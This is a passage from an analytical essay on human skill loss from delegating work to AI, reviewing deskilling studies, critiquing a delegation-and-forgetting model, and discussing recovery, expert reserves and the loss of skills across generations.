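The country has relied on AI for decades, while most of the experiments lasted less than an afternoon. The table shows whether people already had the skill, how long they used the machine and when they last took an unaided test. It includes a trial that Fan cites, in which Barcaui gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without a chatbot.

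| Study | Skill already formed? | Use of the machine | Last unaided test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinta-Kahila's accountants | Yes | More than ten years | After the system went | Several tasks forgotten |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | About three months, on some days | During the same months | Lower |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes for six doctors, partly for seven | 69 to 312 colonoscopies each | In the months after removal | No clear change |
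| Liu and colleagues | Partly | 10 to 15 minutes | Straight afterwards | Lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Partly | Four class sessions | In the same session | Lower with the chatbot, unchanged with the tutor |
| Anthropic's engineers | No | One task | Straight afterwards | Lower |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | No | One session | Two days later | Lower |
| Barcaui's undergraduates | No | A period of study | 45 days later | 11 points lower |
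| Contractor and Reyes | No | One session | A week later | Higher |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | No | Initial training | Over the next 1,000 examinations | Higher |

Only the accountants and the Polish doctors appear to have got worse at something they had mastered, and carelessness explains the doctors' results at least as well as decay does. Most of the other bad results show people failing to learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly concludes that the results from the Turkish school, the fraction problems and the engineers do not by themselves establish durable skill loss.

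This should not reassure the country much. Arthur and colleagues found large losses after a year of disuse, and no experiment with AI has kept people away from a skill for that long. The evidence about learning is also more worrying for the country than the evidence about doctors. Experienced people retire, and if their successors learn with a machine that gives answers, skills can disappear even if nobody who has them forgets them.

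None of these studies measured recovery. To do that, researchers would have to find people who had lost a skill, retrain them, and record how long they took to return to their old level. Pedersen and colleagues came closest, but they found no loss, so there was no recovery to measure. A judge therefore cannot yet tell whether Beth has a recoverable ability, meaning one she lacks now but could regain by training within a stated time.

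### How to run a sound test

A survey would be much cheaper than a test, but people are poor judges of their own skills. The Turkish students, for example, had learned less and didn't notice. Lenharo mentions a survey in which 77% of American physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but this doesn't show that they had lost any.

In a sound test, researchers measure people's skill before AI arrives and then randomly assign them to work with or without it, so that a busy winter or a change in patients affects both groups equally. If the Polish clinics had kept half of their doctors away from AI, the suspension of screening would have mattered far less. Nineteen doctors would still have been too few, because a study of doctors' skill needs many doctors as well as many patients.

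The test problems should be equally hard each time and new to everyone. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes occasionally giving clinicians cases with AI switched off and comparing their results with how they did on similar cases at the start. It also warns against just comparing heavy users of AI with light ones. Doctors get more help with difficult cases, so the heaviest users may do worse later because their patients were harder to diagnose. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but the people who asked may have been slower to begin with.

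Researchers could test doctors on recorded colonoscopies in which the growths have already been located. No patient would be at risk, and every doctor would face the same cases. Recordings would not test how well a doctor handles the instrument, but they would test detection, which is the part that AI takes over.

Testers have to make sure that participants work unaided. Fan describes data from a learning platform where, after ChatGPT appeared, students' scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. Participants also need a reason to try. If a doctor finds more growths when she knows that each miss counts against her, her earlier misses were due to inattention. A few warm-up cases would show whether a doctor is rusty for ten minutes or no longer knows what to look for.

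Some tests should let people use AI but have it give wrong answers. A person who only supervises AI may never need to make a diagnosis unaided, but she does need to notice a bad one. Tsipursky cites an experiment with 758 knowledge workers in which those with AI were 19% less likely to solve a problem that researchers had chosen because AI handled it badly. The workers with AI had not necessarily lost any knowledge, but they had trusted it when they shouldn't have, which an ordinary unaided test would not have revealed.

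The researchers should test again after months and years, but every test is also practice. Someone who has to read a map for the study every January may remember how only because of those tests. To allow for this, the researchers could test some people only at the end. Anyone who has declined should then get a fixed amount of training and another test, and a group of complete beginners should get the same training. If Beth is back to 17 patients out of 20 after a month and the beginners are still at 8, she had kept more of her ability than her first score suggested.

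It is too late to test people in the country before AI arrived, but older doctors may still have their medical school exam results, and an examiner could give them the same papers again. A doctor who passed at twenty-five and fails at sixty has lost some ability, though age may be partly the cause. Younger people who have always worked with AI have no such record, so an examiner could compare them only with their grandparents at the same age, or with people in another country who learned without it.

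Finding polyps and working with fractions are easy to test because there is a right answer. The abilities that matter most in the country are planning one's life and taking part in government, and none of these experiments tested either. An examiner could give citizens an unfamiliar budget with an absurd figure in it and see who objects, or ask them to argue both sides of a proposed tax without help. To test whether a woman can plan her life, the examiner can check whether she considered alternatives and can give reasons for her choice, but he can't mark the choice itself right or wrong. If a machine has planned her life for thirty years, she may also pass by repeating the reasons the machine gave.

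## Estimating how much practice is enough and whether lost ability returns

If disuse can destroy an ability, a person's choices from her capability set today affect what that set will contain later. Heckman and Corbin (2016), in *Capabilities and Skills*, call the capability approach "intrinsically static" because it takes people's skills as given without explaining how they form. Economists who study human development treat skills as a stock that people build up over a lifetime. Heckman and Corbin write that "skill begets skill" because people who already have some skill get more out of further training, and that gaps in skill become harder to repair with age.

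To judge the country that has relied on AI for decades, we would like to know how much practice maintains an ability and how long a lost one takes to return. No experiment with AI has run long enough to show either. Park, Kim and Han (2026) estimate both with a mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox*. They conclude that human ability collapses once AI becomes about 85% as capable as an expert, and that the collapse is practically irreversible. The model is useful for thinking about practice, but the evidence for these conclusions is weak, and one of them conflicts with the model's equation.

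### A model of practice and forgetting

Let H be people's ability at some kind of work, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and let D be delegation, from 0 for no tasks to 1 for all of them. Ability changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first half of the right-hand side describes learning. The learning rate α sets the overall speed. The factor (1 − D) is the share of tasks people still do themselves, so they learn nothing if they delegate everything. The factor (1 − H) slows learning as they approach mastery, when there is less left to learn. The factor (H + ε) makes learning faster for people who already have some ability, much as Heckman and Corbin describe. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues usually set at 0.01, represents how education and training can help people who have no ability left.

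The second half, forgetting, equals the forgetting rate β times people's current ability times the share of tasks they delegate. Suppose people have 80% of full ability and delegate half their tasks. With the values used in the simulations, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, they gain about 0.004 by learning and lose 0.012 by forgetting in one unit of time, so their ability falls by 0.008.

A second equation describes delegation:

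dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's ability, measured on the same scale as H. When K is greater than H, people delegate more, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. The last term is social pressure, where δ is its strength and D̄ is the average delegation of everyone else. The factors D and (1 − D) keep delegation between 0 (none) and 1 (all).

The two equations form a feedback loop in which people delegate because the machine is better, forget because they delegate, and so widen the machine's lead. The loop can settle in two states. In one, people have full ability and delegate nothing, which is stable as long as K is below 1. In the other, they have no ability and delegate everything, which is roughly where the country might be.

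The model assumes that people hand over whatever a machine does better, which isn't always true. The woman who gardens could presumably have a machine do it, but she likes gardening. Park and colleagues also consider people who spend the time they save on a second skill. Overall ability then rises modestly, until AI masters the second skill too and people lose both. But if people enjoy the second skill enough to keep doing it themselves, they need not lose it.

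### Three calculations from the equation

The three calculations below are worked out from the first equation and are not the paper's own results.

The first concerns full delegation. If D is 1, nobody learns anything and the equation reduces to dH/dt = −βH. Ability therefore shrinks by a constant proportion:

H(t) = H(0) · exp(−βt)

With a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week, 12 weeks of full delegation would leave exp(−0.24), or 79%, of the original ability. After a year 35% would be left, and after five years less than 1%. Park and colleagues chose 0.02 to reproduce the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, so the match between that fall and the 21% loss at 12 weeks is not evidence for the model.

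The second concerns people who go on doing some of the work. If delegation stays constant, ability stops changing when people learn as fast as they forget. Ignoring ε, which makes little difference unless ability is very low, this happens at

H = 1 − (β/α) · D/(1 − D)

If forgetting is a tenth as fast as learning (β/α = 0.1), people keep 80% of their ability when D/(1 − D) = 2, which means delegating two thirds of their tasks and doing a third unaided. Ability falls faster as unaided work becomes scarcer. Cutting unaided work from a half to a third of tasks lowers ability from 90% to 80%, but cutting it from a fifth to a tenth lowers ability from 60% to 10%.

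The third calculation gives the time that ability takes to return. Suppose people have lost everything and then stop using the machine altogether, so both H and D start at zero. The time to reach a level H is

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε at 0.01, ability recovers to half its full level after about 4.6/α, or 92 units of time at the simulations' learning rate of α = 0.05. Park and colleagues give the timescale as 1/(αε), which is 2,000 units, and say that reaching half takes about that long. This overestimates the time because learning is that slow only at the beginning and speeds up as people recover ability. A test of different values of ε elsewhere in the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is much closer to 92 than to 2,000.

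At the simulations' rates, people who delegate everything take about 154 units of time to fall from full ability to 1%, and they would need less time than that to regain half of it. Recovery time depends only weakly on ε. If ε were a hundred times smaller, recovery would take only about twice as long.

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The equation supports this only if people relearn extremely slowly. If they relearn faster, the loss lasts because they keep delegating. Once their ability is near zero, the machine is far better than they are, so they have good reason to keep using it and never get the practice that would restore their ability. The country's inhabitants could be stuck this way even if each of them could relearn medicine in a few years.

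### The threshold and the 20% rule

To find the point of collapse, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation, for AI systems of different ability (K). Below K = 0.80, people kept more than 80% of their full ability. At 0.85 they ended with 59%, at 0.90 with 16%, and at 0.95 with less than 5%. The steepest fall came near 0.85, and it stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 under different assumptions about learning, forgetting and social pressure.

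The threshold also depends on people's initial ability and how much they already delegate. The simulated people began with about 80% of full ability and delegated about 10% of their tasks, so an AI system at 0.85 was already slightly better than they were. Park and colleagues also ran the equations without random variation for people who began at 95% and delegated 2%, and these people kept nearly all their ability for every K below 1. A threshold of 0.85 may therefore apply to moderately skilled people who have already begun to delegate, but not necessarily to experts who have not.

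The policy results come from simulations at K = 0.90. With no compulsory practice, people ended with 15.9% of full ability. If they had to do 20% of tasks without AI, for example by working one day in five unaided, they ended with 30.5%. This is the basis for the claim that 20% practice preserves 92% more ability. The improvement is large relative to a very low figure, but people still lost more than half of what they started with. This contradicts the statement in the paper's introduction that such a rule would preserve "the majority of human capability". People kept more than half of full ability only when they did 40% of tasks unaided.

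Unreliable AI also helped people keep their ability. When it failed in a quarter of the time steps, people ended with 34.6% of full ability, compared with 12.7% when it never failed. Park and colleagues sensibly suggest planned "fire drills" to get the same benefit. Hospital staff would learn as much from switching the system off on a quiet day, with a second doctor checking, as from having it fail during an emergency.

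The benefit of a 20% rule depends almost entirely on how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn, and Park and colleagues use very different ratios in different parts of the paper. The table shows the results of putting each ratio into the first equation, with ε at 0.01, assuming that people delegate everything they are not required to do. The calculations are again new, and the second row is the invented example from above.

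| Rates | β/α | Ability left at 20% practice | Practice needed to keep 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the Polish doctors (α set to 1) | 0.02 | 92% | 9% of tasks |
| Forgetting a tenth as fast as learning | 0.10 | 61% | 33% |
| Fit to school test scores | 0.31 | 4% | 60% |
| Simulations | 0.60 | 1% | 75% |

The same rule would preserve nearly all ability at the doctors' rates but very little at the schools' rates. The simulations give 30.5% rather than 1% partly because they assume that AI can do only about 70% of tasks, although none of the published equations includes a term for this limit. If the limit means that people can't delegate more than 70% of tasks, a 20% rule would leave them doing 44% of all tasks themselves, and at the schools' rates they would keep about 61% of their ability instead of 4%. But people in the country delegate nearly everything, so they could not rely on the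 remaining tasks to stay in practice.

### Where the rates come from

Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from four earlier findings, calculating each rate from a single loss over a single period. Any downward-sloping curve can be made to fit one such point. They acknowledge this, and say that the evidence supports the decay rates but not yet the threshold.

The decay rates are also open to doubt. The rate for the Polish doctors assumes that they used AI continuously for three months, but they performed nearly half of their later colonoscopies without it. With that level of delegation, and with α at 1 per week and β at 0.02 per week, the full equation predicts that they would lose about 2% of their ability, not 21%. The Turkish students' 17% came from learning less, which belongs in the model's learning term, but Park and colleagues count it as forgetting.

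The paper bases its rate for navigation on a correlation of −0.68 between people's use of GPS and their spatial memory, which it treats as a decline of about 30% over three years. But a correlation measures how closely two things go together, so it can be strong even when the decline is tiny.

For aviation, the model uses a 38% loss of ability because 38% of pilots failed basic tasks that test awareness of the flight. But if 100 pilots all score 75 on a test with a pass mark of 70, and each then drops to 69, they all fail even though each score has fallen by only 8%. Pilots could also lose a great deal of ability and still pass. Park and colleagues defend the conversion by arguing that nearly all the pilots would once have passed, but that doesn't establish how far below the pass mark the failing pilots fell.

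The fit to school scores uses much more data. Park and colleagues fitted their equation to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The scores come from PISA, a test that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives to 15-year-olds every few years. They measured delegation by the spread of the internet in each country and obtained α = 0.013 and β = 0.004. With only three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores.

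However, most of that variation is probably between countries rather than over time. In 2025 Finland scored 469 and Indonesia 364, a gap nearly four times as large as the fall in the OECD average from 2003 to 2022. If the equation starts each country at its own first score, it will fit well even if it explains little about the decline. Having the internet at home is also very different from using it to do one's algebra. And if the rates are per year, which the size of the changes suggests, a learning rate of 0.013 means people starting from nothing would need about 350 years to reach half of full ability. Schools teach children mathematics from almost nothing in about ten years, so 0.013 does not measure how fast a person can learn.

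Assuming a constant rate of forgetting is another weakness. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* cites a study of 205 medical students who had learned resuscitation. They retained 90% after a month, 74% after 18 months, 62% after 30 months and 61% after 42 months. If they had kept losing a tenth of what remained every month, they would have retained 15% after 18 months and about 1% after 42. The study compared different students at each interval, so it measures forgetting imperfectly, but the gap between 1% and 61% is very large. People seem to forget quickly at first and then slowly. Applying a rate from a twelve-week study to a ten-year period could therefore greatly overestimate the loss.

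### What should have happened since GPT-4

Park and colleagues measure K by comparing AI systems with human experts on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, followed by GPT-4o at 0.94 in 2024 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in 2025. They treat these figures as upper limits, because a system that passes a medical exam can't necessarily do a doctor's job. Even so, if their model is right and the figures are roughly accurate, AI has been above the threshold most of the time since 2023.

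People who have delegated most of a job to AI should now show steep losses in ability when tested without it. The losses should have appeared sooner in medical knowledge, where GPT-4 already matched the experts, than in programming, where AI passed the threshold in 2024. People whose ability has collapsed should recover very slowly when they stop using AI.

The fitted rates differ so much that we can't predict how steep the losses should be, and almost any result could be made to fit. Someone who handed over all her work in March 2023 would have about 2% of her ability left by December 2026 at the Polish doctors' rate, and about 91% at the pilots' rate.

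The 2025 PISA results provide an early check because they came after the period that Park and colleagues used. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of students in OECD countries now use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives an average mathematics score of 463, 9 points lower than in 2022. Students typically gain about 20 points in a school year, so the drop equals nearly half a year of learning. Reading fell by 14 points, while science did not change significantly.

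These losses are serious, and reading and mathematics scores have never been lower, but they don't look like a collapse that began with GPT-4. Mathematics had already fallen by 17 points between 2018 and 2022, a period that included the pandemic. The OECD's *Executive Summary* also shows Türkiye improving in all three subjects since 2022, and the United Kingdom gaining 12 points in science. Students who don't use AI for particular schoolwork tasks do better than those who do, perhaps because weaker students ask for more help, but weekly users of AI for general purposes do about as well as non-users.

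The results don't refute the model either. The threshold concerns how good AI is, but people lose ability only if they delegate, and most of the students may not have delegated enough. A student who consults a chatbot every week still sits through lessons and may do most of the thinking herself. A proper test would follow adults who have handed over nearly all of some task for several years. If programmers who stopped writing code in 2024 still did almost as well as before on an unaided test, it would be hard to believe in a threshold of 0.85.

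### How fast people relearn

In the model, H alone determines how fast someone learns. Beth, the doctor who was once good at diagnosis, and Clara, who never learned it, would therefore improve at the same speed if they had the same H. Real people, however, often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, tested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. Each student put twelve stitches in a silicone tube. None had practised for more than an hour in the year since the course. The median time rose from 28.5 minutes just after the course to 34.1 minutes a year later. Errors rose from 42 to 56, and a quality rating fell from 9 to 7 out of 12.

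The students did the task again after a break of about five minutes. Their speed returned to what it had been just after the course. Quality improved but remained lower than before, and they still made a median of five more errors, although that difference could be due to chance. About half an hour of practice restored nearly all the speed they had lost, while the original training took eight hours. Part of the apparent loss may only have been due to the lack of a warm-up, which the students had been allowed in the earlier tests.

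Much longer gaps don't always destroy a skill either. One man practised searching for targets on a display for about 70 sessions, and when he retrained 22 years later, he had kept much of the speed he had gained. In another experiment, people who returned to a task after fifteen and a half years without practice at first performed much like beginners, but after their first rest they jumped to the level of people who had not had the gap. An examiner who tested them only at the start would have concluded that they had lost the skill.

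People who learned a skill thoroughly seem to retain and relearn it more easily. *Effects of the amount of practice and time interval between practice sessions* reports that people relearned a movement task more easily if they had kept practising after they stopped improving. MITRE (2021) describes an older experiment in which people retained a tracking task extremely well for over a year, and their initial proficiency determined how much they retained. Beth may therefore recover quite fast if she was an excellent doctor before she stopped, while Clara would need the whole training because she has no earlier skill to recover.

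Most of this evidence concerns simple tasks that people do with their hands and eyes, and Schildt and colleagues warn that harder skills might not come back so easily. Diagnosis also depends on extensive knowledge, some of which will have changed after twenty years. Nobody appears to have measured how fast people regain the ability to plan their lives or judge a public question, and it would be rash to assume that it returns after one practice session.

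A judge can still estimate how many months of supervised practice Beth would probably need to regain her ability, which is more informative than calling it "lost", and test the estimate on a few doctors like her. The judge should also ask whether anyone could supervise them. ε is fixed in the equation, but in the country it would depend on whether there were still teachers, patients willing to let a learner examine them, and books or machines that could explain how to diagnose.

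### How often people need to practise

The model measures practice by the share of tasks people do unaided, but the timing of practice matters too. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a 2026 review, finds that people retain resuscitation skills better if they spread their training out than if they do it all in one session. Many of the studies it covers were short and some were unreliable, so this doesn't establish which schedule would best preserve skills over decades of disuse.

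The right interval also varies by skill. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, health workers get worse at managing a patient's airway and using a defibrillator four to six months after training. Their skill at keyhole surgery declines after six to eight months, and at inserting a catheter for kidney dialysis only after a year. Some parts of a skill can improve while others decline. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students who had taken a refresher course in reviving newborn babies did worse on a practical exam two months later (14.8 instead of 16.3), but they started ventilation sooner and knew slightly more.

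More practice is not always better. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of training in children's resuscitation, mentions a study in which people could take as many refreshers as they liked but showed no lasting improvement. Some of the research on medical students suggests that retraining every 18 to 24 months is enough to keep at least 70% of the skill. That might amount to a few hours every two years, far less than one working day in five.

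A person can rehearse resuscitation in minutes. But a doctor who practised diagnosis for an afternoon every two years would meet only a handful of diseases, so she would need many more cases, chosen to cover the diseases that matter. She could practise on old records with the answers hidden, so real patients would still get the benefits of AI. People could also keep using AI for most navigation, since a few walks a year with a paper map might well be enough practice for most of them.

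Drills work less well for the abilities that matter most in the country. Debating an invented budget may help citizens judge a real one. But a woman can't learn much about what she wants from life by planning an imaginary life every other January, since she will never have to live with the result. To stay in practice, she has to make some of her own decisions, including a few that could turn out badly.

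## Judging a whole population and the generation that follows

A judge could test everyone in the country that has relied on AI for decades, add up the results, and still misjudge the country. Suppose that in one town every adult has a tenth of a doctor's skill at diagnosis, while in another a tenth of the adults are fully skilled and the rest have no skill. The totals are the same, but only the second town has doctors who could treat patients and train others. A population can also do things that no individual can do alone, such as govern itself, and it continues after all its present members have died.

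### Whose capability it is

Nussbaum, as quoted in *Social Justice for Children* (Schweiger and Graf, 2015), seeks capabilities first for "each and every person" rather than for families, states or other groups, which deserve support because of what they do for people. A family can prosper while its daughters go hungry, and a judge who looked only at the family would miss their hunger.

Other writers think this leaves something out. Ibrahim (2006), in *From Individual to Collective Capabilities*, argues that poor people who form self-help groups can gain new "collective capabilities". In a later essay in *Collectivity in the Capability Approach* (Leßmann and Roche, 2013), she defines these as capabilities that result from people acting together, benefit both the members and the group, and could not be achieved by any member alone. Stewart (2004), in *Groups and capabilities*, gives the example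 of coffee farmers in Colombia. Selling high-quality coffee requires careful warehousing, quality control and marketing, none of which a small farmer could manage alone. Over fifty years the better-off growers built an organisation that could do all three, and it needed the small farmers' crops.

Sen agrees that people depend on each other, but he prefers the term "socially dependent individual capabilities". According to Ibrahim's essay, he makes an exception for capabilities of humanity at large, such as drastically reducing child mortality. Ibrahim also reports the development economist Sabina Alkire's objection that anyone who credits a group with a capability may overlook members who don't value it or whom it harms.

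Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, keeps the term "collective capabilities" but treats them as a subset of personal capabilities, those that people can gain only by acting together. Women without the vote, for example, had to act together to win it, but each woman then had the capability to vote. Learning a foreign language requires a teacher or at least some books, but no group has to act. Robeyns also warns against mistaking a social structure that shapes people's capabilities for a capability.

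On Robeyns's account, if a country can no longer run a hospital without AI, the losers are patients and would-be doctors, not the country as a separate being. But anyone judging the population still has to examine hospitals, medical schools and parliaments, because tests of individuals won't show whether people can work together. Ten thousand citizens might each be able to follow a budget without any of them knowing how to run a meeting, form a party or reach a compromise.

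An average also fails to distinguish the two towns, because they have the same average skill at diagnosis even though only one has any doctors. In her 2004 paper, Stewart describes a group's capabilities as the average of its members', which suits her purpose of comparing groups. In Northern Ireland, for example, Catholics were about 40% of the population but only 8% of the police.

### An option that not everyone can take at once

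In an example from Kaushik Basu, either of two spouses could hold a demanding job, but not both at the same time while their children were small. The same problem can arise across a whole country. Suppose 200 doctors can still teach, each can take five students a year, and hardly anyone applies for the 1,000 places. Any of the country's half a million eighteen-year-olds who applied would get in, so each has a real opportunity to train as a doctor. A judge who added up these opportunities would count half a million possible doctors a year, when only 1,000 could train.

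G. A. Cohen described a similar situation in his 1983 article *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom*. Ten people are in a locked room with a key that will let out only the first person to use it. Nobody wants to leave. Each person is free to go, because the others won't stop her, but her freedom depends on the others staying. Cohen concluded that people can be individually free but collectively unfree.

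Most societies have options like this, and they are usually harmless. Not everyone could be a dentist, for example, but not everyone wants to be one. The limit would matter in the country if many people wanted to train at once, perhaps because the machines had failed or the company running them had abused its power. A judge should therefore ask how many people could take up an option at the same time, and how fast that number could grow.

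Robeyns also describes the converse case, which she takes from Rutger Claassen. A child is well protected against measles only if enough other families choose vaccination, so one person's capability depends on what others do. An eighteen-year-old who wants to study medicine similarly depends on enough older people having practised it. If they have all stopped, she loses the opportunity, even though she never delegated anything to a machine. Even someone who thinks adults may do as they like with their own abilities has a reason to care about this disuse, because it reduces other people's options.

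### When a reserve of experts is enough

People have always relied on specialists. Most adults today can't set a broken leg or wire a house, and are no worse off for it. If the country kept a reserve of skilled people, its people might seem to be in the same position.

How big the reserve needs to be depends on its purpose. Suppose 10,000 doctors in a country of 50 million still diagnose without AI. If every machine failed, there would be one doctor for every 5,000 people, compared with roughly one for every 300 in rich countries today. Many patients would go untreated. But 10,000 doctors would be plenty for checking the machines, because a few thousand randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate an overall error rate quite closely, however large the population is. When a doctor and a better machine disagree, though, the doctor is often wrong, so the checkers would have to follow patients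 until it became clear who was right.

The reserve must also stay in practice, so some patients, or at least some realistic cases, have to go to humans first. It needs more than skilled individuals. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that organisations wrongly expect human ability to return by itself when they withdraw an AI system. They may instead be short of skilled staff, nobody may remember what everyone once knew without being told, and people may no longer trust their own judgement. He offers no new measurements of this, but the accountants who forgot routine tasks after ten years with an automated system are an example.

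A reserve can't replace everyone else's ability to plan their lives or take part in government. Ten thousand people who could follow public questions on behalf of 50 million would be a ruling class, even if they were kind and well informed. The others would depend on their goodwill, much as the poor subjects depended on Pettit's potentate. Relying on specialists works in ordinary societies partly because patients and voters can still judge, at least roughly, whether the specialists are serving them. A reserve may therefore be enough for diagnosis, navigation and surveying, but the ability to hold it to account has to be widespread.

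### Eight successors for every ten experts

The first people to hand their work to machines may, like Anna, keep abilities they no longer use, but their children may, like Clara, never develop them. A reserve of skilled people that is large enough today will shrink if its members train too few successors.

Let N₀ be the number of skilled people now, and r the average number of successors each of them trains. After g generations the number is

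N = N₀ × rᵍ

If each skilled person trains 0.8 successors on average (r = 0.8), 10,000 skilled people become 8,000 in the next generation and about 1,070 after ten generations. The table compares other values of r.

| Successors per skilled person | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | 9,500 | 7,740 | 5,990 |
| 0.8 | 8,000 | 3,280 | 1,070 |
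| 0.5 | 5,000 | 310 | 10 |

Ten generations take 250 years or more, so at 0.8 each person would see only a small part of the decline. Each generation would find medicine a slightly rarer profession than its parents had.

In reality r would change over time. It might rise if scarcity made doctors better paid or more admired, and fall once there were too few to staff a teaching hospital or cover every branch of medicine. Skill can also decline along with numbers. If each generation learned 95% of what its teachers knew, the tenth would have about 60% of the original skill.

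Recovery could be much faster than decline. Doctors who train 0.8 successors each probably lack students rather than time to teach. If the last 1,070 doctors each trained three successors, and each of those trained three more, there would be about 9,600 doctors after two generations. The loss is mostly reversible as long as some competent teachers remain. If the last of them dies without a successor, people have to relearn the skill from records or start again.

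### Tasmania

Tasmania is the best-known case of a people losing techniques, and one of the most disputed. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and only about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists find bone tools and fish remains in older sites, but both disappear by about 3,500 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the population had been too small to keep up its more difficult skills.

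In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people get lucky and surpass it, and a large population contains more of these. Let α be how far the most common copy falls short, β how much copies vary, and N the number of people learning. Average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore holds steady when N equals exp(α/β − 0.577). If α is 8 times β, this takes about 1,670 people. For a harder skill, with α at 9 times β, it takes about 4,550, which is more than the population of Tasmania. (These two ratios are only examples.)

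The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on the climate and on how often groups move, not on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues went further in 2016, arguing that neither archaeology nor the study of living peoples supports a general link between population size and cultural complexity. Others have suggested that Tasmanians gave up fish because seals and other foods were more worth the effort.

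This resembles the disagreement about the country. Even if the Tasmanians stopped fishing for good reasons, their descendants might not have known how to start again. If Henrich's model is right, the country's 50 million people also offer less protection than they seem to, because protection depends on how many of them are learning the skill. But the learners in his model could copy only each other. In his book *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes the Inuit of north-western Greenland, who lost the kayak and the bow after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the people who knew how to make them. They relearned these skills some forty years later, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived. If the whole world had relied on AI for decades, there might be no outsiders to teach the lost skills.

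### What records leave out

Libraries alone may not protect a country from losses like these. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found that written knowledge was not enough even for designing nuclear weapons, one of the best-documented technologies of the twentieth century. The American designers they interviewed described relying on judgement acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have but have not put into words or equations. They concluded that if design stopped and nobody passed this knowledge on, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". People who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the process instead of just copying it.

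An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s suggests that reinvention might not take long. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons to design a nuclear bomb from public information. In under three years they had what the laboratory considered a credible design. But they never built it, and they could ask experienced designers how a test would turn out.

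Manufacturing can be harder to revive than design. The United States Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material for one of its warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left. When engineers produced the material again, it did not work properly. They eventually found that the original had contained an impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers could not have written this down, because they had not known the impurity mattered.

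These cases suggest that records make it much easier to regain a skill, since people at least know that it is possible and roughly how it works. Records help least with things that experts do without noticing, and diagnosis probably involves many such things.

### AI as the teacher

AI could solve part of this problem. It can give a student thousands of cases with immediate feedback, including diseases that a human teacher might see once in a career. The Polish doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI did at least as well unaided as those who learned without it. If machines could teach medicine, the country could train more than 1,000 students a year even with 200 human teachers, and the skill could survive the death of the last human expert.

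However, a teaching system can't train doctors after it has failed, so people who want human doctors in case every AI system stops working have to train them beforehand. If they only fear that one company might withdraw its service, a separate copy of the teaching system would be enough.

Errors are harder to catch when students learn diagnosis entirely from one AI system, because they will probably learn its mistakes too. Schools could reduce this risk by using several independent systems and showing students what happened to real patients. With those precautions, AI may well be a better teacher than a shrinking group of out-of-practice human experts. But there would then be a shortage of students, because a machine that can teach diagnosis can also do it, which gives young people less reason to learn.

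### Fewer students and narrower jobs

Students may already be turning away from one subject that AI does well. In the United States, enrolment in computer science has recently fallen after years of growth.

If the number of new programmers fell by a fifth and stayed there, the profession would slowly shrink by about a fifth, since programmers work for decades, and then stop shrinking. The fall may also be temporary. According to the Computing Research Association, the number of new computer science majors in the United States roughly halved between 2000 and 2007, after the dot-com crash, and later rose well above its old level. Students seem to follow the job market, and some of those who now avoid computing may learn something equally demanding. However, enrolment figures can also hide a loss of skill, because they include students who let AI do their coursework.

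Evidence about jobs is equally indirect. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, used a government-sponsored database of American occupations to track changes in the abilities, skills and knowledge that jobs required between 2011 and 2025. They scored each requirement by its importance to the job and the level of proficiency needed, and estimated its exposure to AI. Within an occupation, the required level rose slightly more for the abilities most exposed to AI. But when they combined all the requirements of each of 372 occupations, overall requirements had fallen more in the more exposed occupations. A rise of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 exposure scale went with a fall of 3.5 or 6.5 percentage points in overall requirements, depending on how they measured exposure.

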